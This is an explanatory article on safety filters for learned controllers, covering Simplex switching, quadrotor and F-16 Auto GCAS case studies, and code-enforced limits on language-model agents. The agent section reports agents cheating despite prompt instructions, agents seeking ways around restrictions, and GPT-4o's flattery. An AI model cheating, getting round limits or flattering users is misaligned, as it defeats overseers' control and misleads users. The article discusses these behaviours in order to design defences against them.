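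2. A simple, trusted controller can keep the system safe, though it may do the job slowly or badly.
3. A switch checks each proposal and gives control to the trusted controller when necessary.

The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still recover. Let R be the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. In state s, the switch allows a proposed action a only if

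N(s, a) ⊆ R

Here N(s, a) is the set of all states the system could be in at the next check. If any of them is outside R, the trusted controller acts instead. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, however bad the learned policy is. Engineers only need to prove properties of the trusted controller, the switch and their model of the system, which is far easier than proving them for a large network.

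Suppose a network is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the trusted controller simply brakes. After a delay of 0.3 seconds, the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs this many metres to stop:

0.3v + v² ÷ (2 × 6)

The car is 43 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. The switch checks every tenth of a second, and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the next check the car would be 41.0 metres away at 20.2 m/s and would need 40.1 metres to stop, so the switch allows it. The network then outputs the same acceleration. This time the car would end up 39.0 metres away and need 40.8 metres to stop, so the switch blocks it. The car brakes and stops about 0.9 metres short of the obstacle.

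A switch that triggered only when the car was 30 metres from the obstacle would act too late. Even at an initial speed of 20 m/s, the car would hit the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s.

Systems with many variables need a more general measure of how close they are to the edge of R. Cao and colleagues compute a margin from a model of the system. With a single variable it would be

m = 1 − (x ÷ L)²

where x is the distance from the normal state and L is the largest distance from which the trusted controller can recover. The margin is 1 in the normal state and 0 at the edge. If engineers set the switch to act at a margin of 0.36, the trusted controller takes over when x reaches 80% of L.

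### Quadrotors in unfamiliar caves

In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) tested a similar combination on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft. It had to fly between points more than 25 metres apart without hitting anything. They trained the learned controller in one space, then tested it there and in a space with a different layout. They did this once with simple artificial obstacles and once with caves and tunnels reconstructed from scans of real ones.

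The learned controller draws 1,024 sequences of rotor commands from a distribution that a network has learned, simulates each one, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. The safety controller plans a collision-free route to the goal, and an optimiser works out how to fly it. People wrote the optimiser's costs and constraints, but not an if-then rule for each situation. Another learned component estimates how unfamiliar the surroundings are and switches to the safety controller when they are too unfamiliar.

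The table gives the share of 100 flights that reached the goal and the average time they took.

| Controller | Simple space, familiar | Simple space, unfamiliar | Caves, familiar | Caves, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100%, 36 s | 71%, 28 s | 88%, 43 s | 76%, 38 s |
| Safety | 100%, 40 s | 94%, 60 s | 93%, 145 s | 86%, 133 s |
| Combined | 99%, 39 s | 92%, 51 s | 92%, 46 s | 84%, 51 s |
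| Sampling without learning | 98%, 35 s | 93%, 37 s | 90%, 46 s | 78%, 41 s |

In unfamiliar surroundings, the learned controller's success rate fell by 29 points in the simple space and 12 in the caves, compared with 6 and 7 for the safety controller. The combined controller's success rate stayed within two points of the safety controller's everywhere, and in the caves it took less than 40% of the time.

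The planner in the last row also samples command sequences, but from an ordinary bell curve instead of a learned distribution. In the unfamiliar simple space, it succeeded about as often as the combined controller and was 14 seconds faster. In the unfamiliar caves, it succeeded six percentage points less often, but with 100 flights each, that gap could easily be chance. The filter clearly repaired most of the learned controller's weakness, but this is a weaker argument for learning because a good planner with no learned part was a serious alternative for this task.

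Unlike Simplex, this switch reacts to unfamiliar surroundings and doesn't check whether the safety controller can still recover. Ward and colleagues note that it often hands over control near obstacles or in difficult states, which may be why the combined controller did slightly worse than the safety controller alone.

### When overrides disrupt learning

Cao and colleagues studied policies protected by a filter while they were still learning. They used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, controlling blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and steering a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table shows the score (higher is better) followed by the number of safety violations, both averaged over five runs. Scores are comparable only within a column.

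| Method | Pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 1; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Simplex | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 18; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
| Barrier filter | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| Gradual blend | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

Simplex prevented every violation in the two simpler tasks, although it lowered the score by a fifth with the pole. With the quadrotor it removed 98% of the violations, but the policy learned almost nothing. Cao and colleagues conclude that abrupt overrides do much worse than their own method, a gradual blend, on both harder tasks. Simplex did much worse only with the quadrotor, since its result with the four-legged robot was close to the blend's.

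The barrier filter adjusts a proposed action until it satisfies a limit, instead of replacing it. With the four-legged robot, it led to nine times as many violations as no protection, so adding a filter can make a system less safe.

Overrides disrupt learning because they hide the consequences of the policy's choices. When the trusted controller takes over, a slightly bad proposal and a terrible one lead to the same result, so training can't favour the better one. The problem grows when the trusted controller steers towards a different target from the task's. In one test, the trusted controller always steered the cart back to the centre, while the task was to hold it 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With abrupt switching, the overrides stopped becoming less frequent after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled.

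The gradual blend mixes the two controllers' actions:

action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × trusted action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) ÷ (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin and p sets how late the trusted controller gains influence. If p is 4, the trusted controller has 12% of the influence at a margin of 0.5, 36% at 0.25, and all of it at zero. Training adjusts p, so the learned part of the system has some control over how early its own limit takes effect. But people fixed the rule that the trusted controller takes over completely at the boundary.

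Overrides can't disrupt a policy's learning once training has finished, but frequent overrides can still make it perform poorly by putting it in situations that were rare in training.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, avoid overrides by restricting what the policy can choose. Their policy flies a simulated quadcopter by picking from a fixed set A of hand-designed controllers, each of which is meant to keep the aircraft within a safe set X. If F(x, a) is the state that follows when the policy picks controller a in state x, the requirement is

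F(x, a) ∈ X for every x in X and every a in A

A policy that meets this requirement can't leave the safe set even at the start of training, when its choices are little better than random. Every policy evaluated stayed safe in simulation. But in the proof, each controller has its own safe region. Switching repeatedly between two controllers that are each stable can make an aircraft unstable, so the guarantee requires a single region that none of the controllers lets the system leave.

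### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has used a filter of this kind on F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It protects against human pilots' mistakes, but its check would be the same if a learned policy were flying.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it decides:

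1. It uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a stored map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow, using a model of the recovery manoeuvre.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If they are about to meet, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

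Engineers had to decide how early the system should act. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The results suggested that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could succeed. That time has to cover errors in the sensors, the map and the predicted manoeuvre. One F-16 was flying at 652 knots when the system rescued it in 2016, and at that speed an aircraft travels about 500 metres in 1.5 seconds.

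*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the mission, and their third was to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it saves nobody if they do. Older systems that only gave warnings had so many false alarms that some pilots switched them off, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a warning anyway.

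AGCAS still sometimes activates when it isn't needed. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes a pilot from a test squadron who counted three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours. Other pilots mentioned problems in close formation and in low attacks on ground targets. These are anecdotes, and test pilots fly unusual manoeuvres, so they allow only a rough comparison. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year. At the test squadron's rate, they would have about 360 unnecessary pull-ups a year, compared with one or two rescues. The system may still be worth having, because a missed pull-up kills the pilot, while an unnecessary one usually just spoils a manoeuvre.

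Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but the evidence for individual rescues is good. In two cases in 2020, pilots passed out during hard turns and woke while the aircraft was already pulling up. In Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, the Air Force Safety Center said the pilots' own actions would have come too late.

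A count of rescues doesn't show what proportion of crashes the system prevents. The laboratory puts that proportion at 98%, but Lyons and colleagues describe this as a design goal based on past accidents. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. If those tests were representative, they support a failure rate below about 1 in 560 pull-ups, by the 3 ÷ T rule for failure-free tests.

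Pilots also wanted to be able to override the system at any time. NLR quotes a test engineer, Mark Skoog, who found that overriding it for 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The system in service still has an override, which gives the pilot the final decision but makes the system less protective.

### Fixed steps for language-model agents

Programmers can put similar limits around a language-model agent by fixing the order of its steps in ordinary code. Suppose a shop uses a model to handle refund requests. The code passes each message to the model, which picks out the order number and the reason. The code then looks up the order, makes sure nobody has already refunded it, caps the refund at the price paid, and sends anything over £100 to a member of staff. The model drafts the reply but has no access to the payment system.

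The shop can't refund an order twice or pay back more than the customer spent, however badly the model misreads a message. It can still refund someone who invents a reason, because the code can't check whether the reason is true. A cap on total refunds per day would limit that loss, as a cap on total orders would have limited Knight's.

Limits in code are much stronger than instructions in a prompt. In tests by Phan and colleagues, such instructions didn't reliably stop agents from cheating. An agent without permission to read a file can't open it, regardless of its prompt. But an agent that can run any command may look for a way around a restriction, so the strongest arrangement gives the model no general access.

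The Simplex idea of recoverable states also applies to agents. When an agent tries to delete a file, code can instead move it to a folder from which staff can restore it for 30 days. Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, so any check has to come before the agent sends it.

An agent limited to a fixed sequence of steps fails, or has to ask for help, whenever a task needs a step that the programmers left out. In an invented example, an unrestricted agent completes 90 of every 100 tasks and does serious harm in 2, while an agent with fixed steps completes 75 and does serious harm in 0.2 on average. The fixed steps therefore lose 15 completed tasks and prevent 1.8 harmful ones. They are worth having if the damage from one harmful case outweighs the benefit of about eight completed tasks. That might not be true of an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but it would be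 true of one that can delete a customer database. The number of lost tasks depends on how varied the work is, so a company has to measure it on its own tasks.

### Dangers that a filter misses

Stating a limit for a filter to enforce takes knowledge. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares what learning methods require with what they guarantee. Reinforcement learning without a model of the system requires very little knowledge and has no built-in guarantee. Methods with guarantees need people to supply more, such as the form of the system's equations or a bound on its errors. A filter can reduce how much people need to know, though. The designers of Auto GCAS, for example, had to model the ground and one manoeuvre, but not air combat.

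The guarantee holds only if the model is right. In the braking example, suppose the road is wet and the car can slow at only 4 m/s². The switch is still set for 6 m/s², so it brakes at the same point, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

A filter can also fail when its information is wrong. If it shares a faulty sensor with the policy, it may miss a real danger or react to one that doesn't exist, as MCAS did. Auto GCAS relies on a stored map, so it can't avoid a mast built after the map was made.

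A filter can also encourage the behaviour it protects against. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may fly more aggressively if they believe the system will always save them. Training could affect a learned policy even more strongly. If the reward counts only speed and the filter prevents every crash in the simulator, training doesn't penalise the policy for operating close to a crash. The policy may then spend much of its time where small errors in the filter's model matter most.

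Many harms can't be defined precisely enough for a hand-written limit. OpenAI could not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery by capping a measured quantity, because the same sentence can be fair praise for one essay and flattery for another. A second learned model could judge each answer, but the limit would then be a learned policy too, with the same kinds of weakness.

### Conditions for a useful filter

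Filters are most reliable when a few measurable quantities define the danger, as height, speed and terrain do for an F-16. When the harm is hard to define, people can often limit something related to it, such as how much money an agent can spend or how fast a car can drive near pedestrians. Such a limit won't prevent every harmful action, but it can keep one mistake from doing severe damage.

The fallback has to work from every state in which the filter might use it. Braking is a good fallback on an empty road but a poor one with a lorry close behind. The quadrotor's safety controller may have done worse when it took over in the middle of a difficult flight, so engineers should test the handover from awkward states as well as each controller separately.

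Independent information helps with faulty sensors, and wider margins help with errors in the model. If the car's designers had assumed wet-road braking of 4 m/s², the trusted controller would allow 56 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 39. The car would be safe in the rain but would brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an unnecessary intervention. If the intervention is dangerous, as hard braking on a motorway can be, engineers need a gentler fallback that starts sooner or a more accurate measurement of the road.
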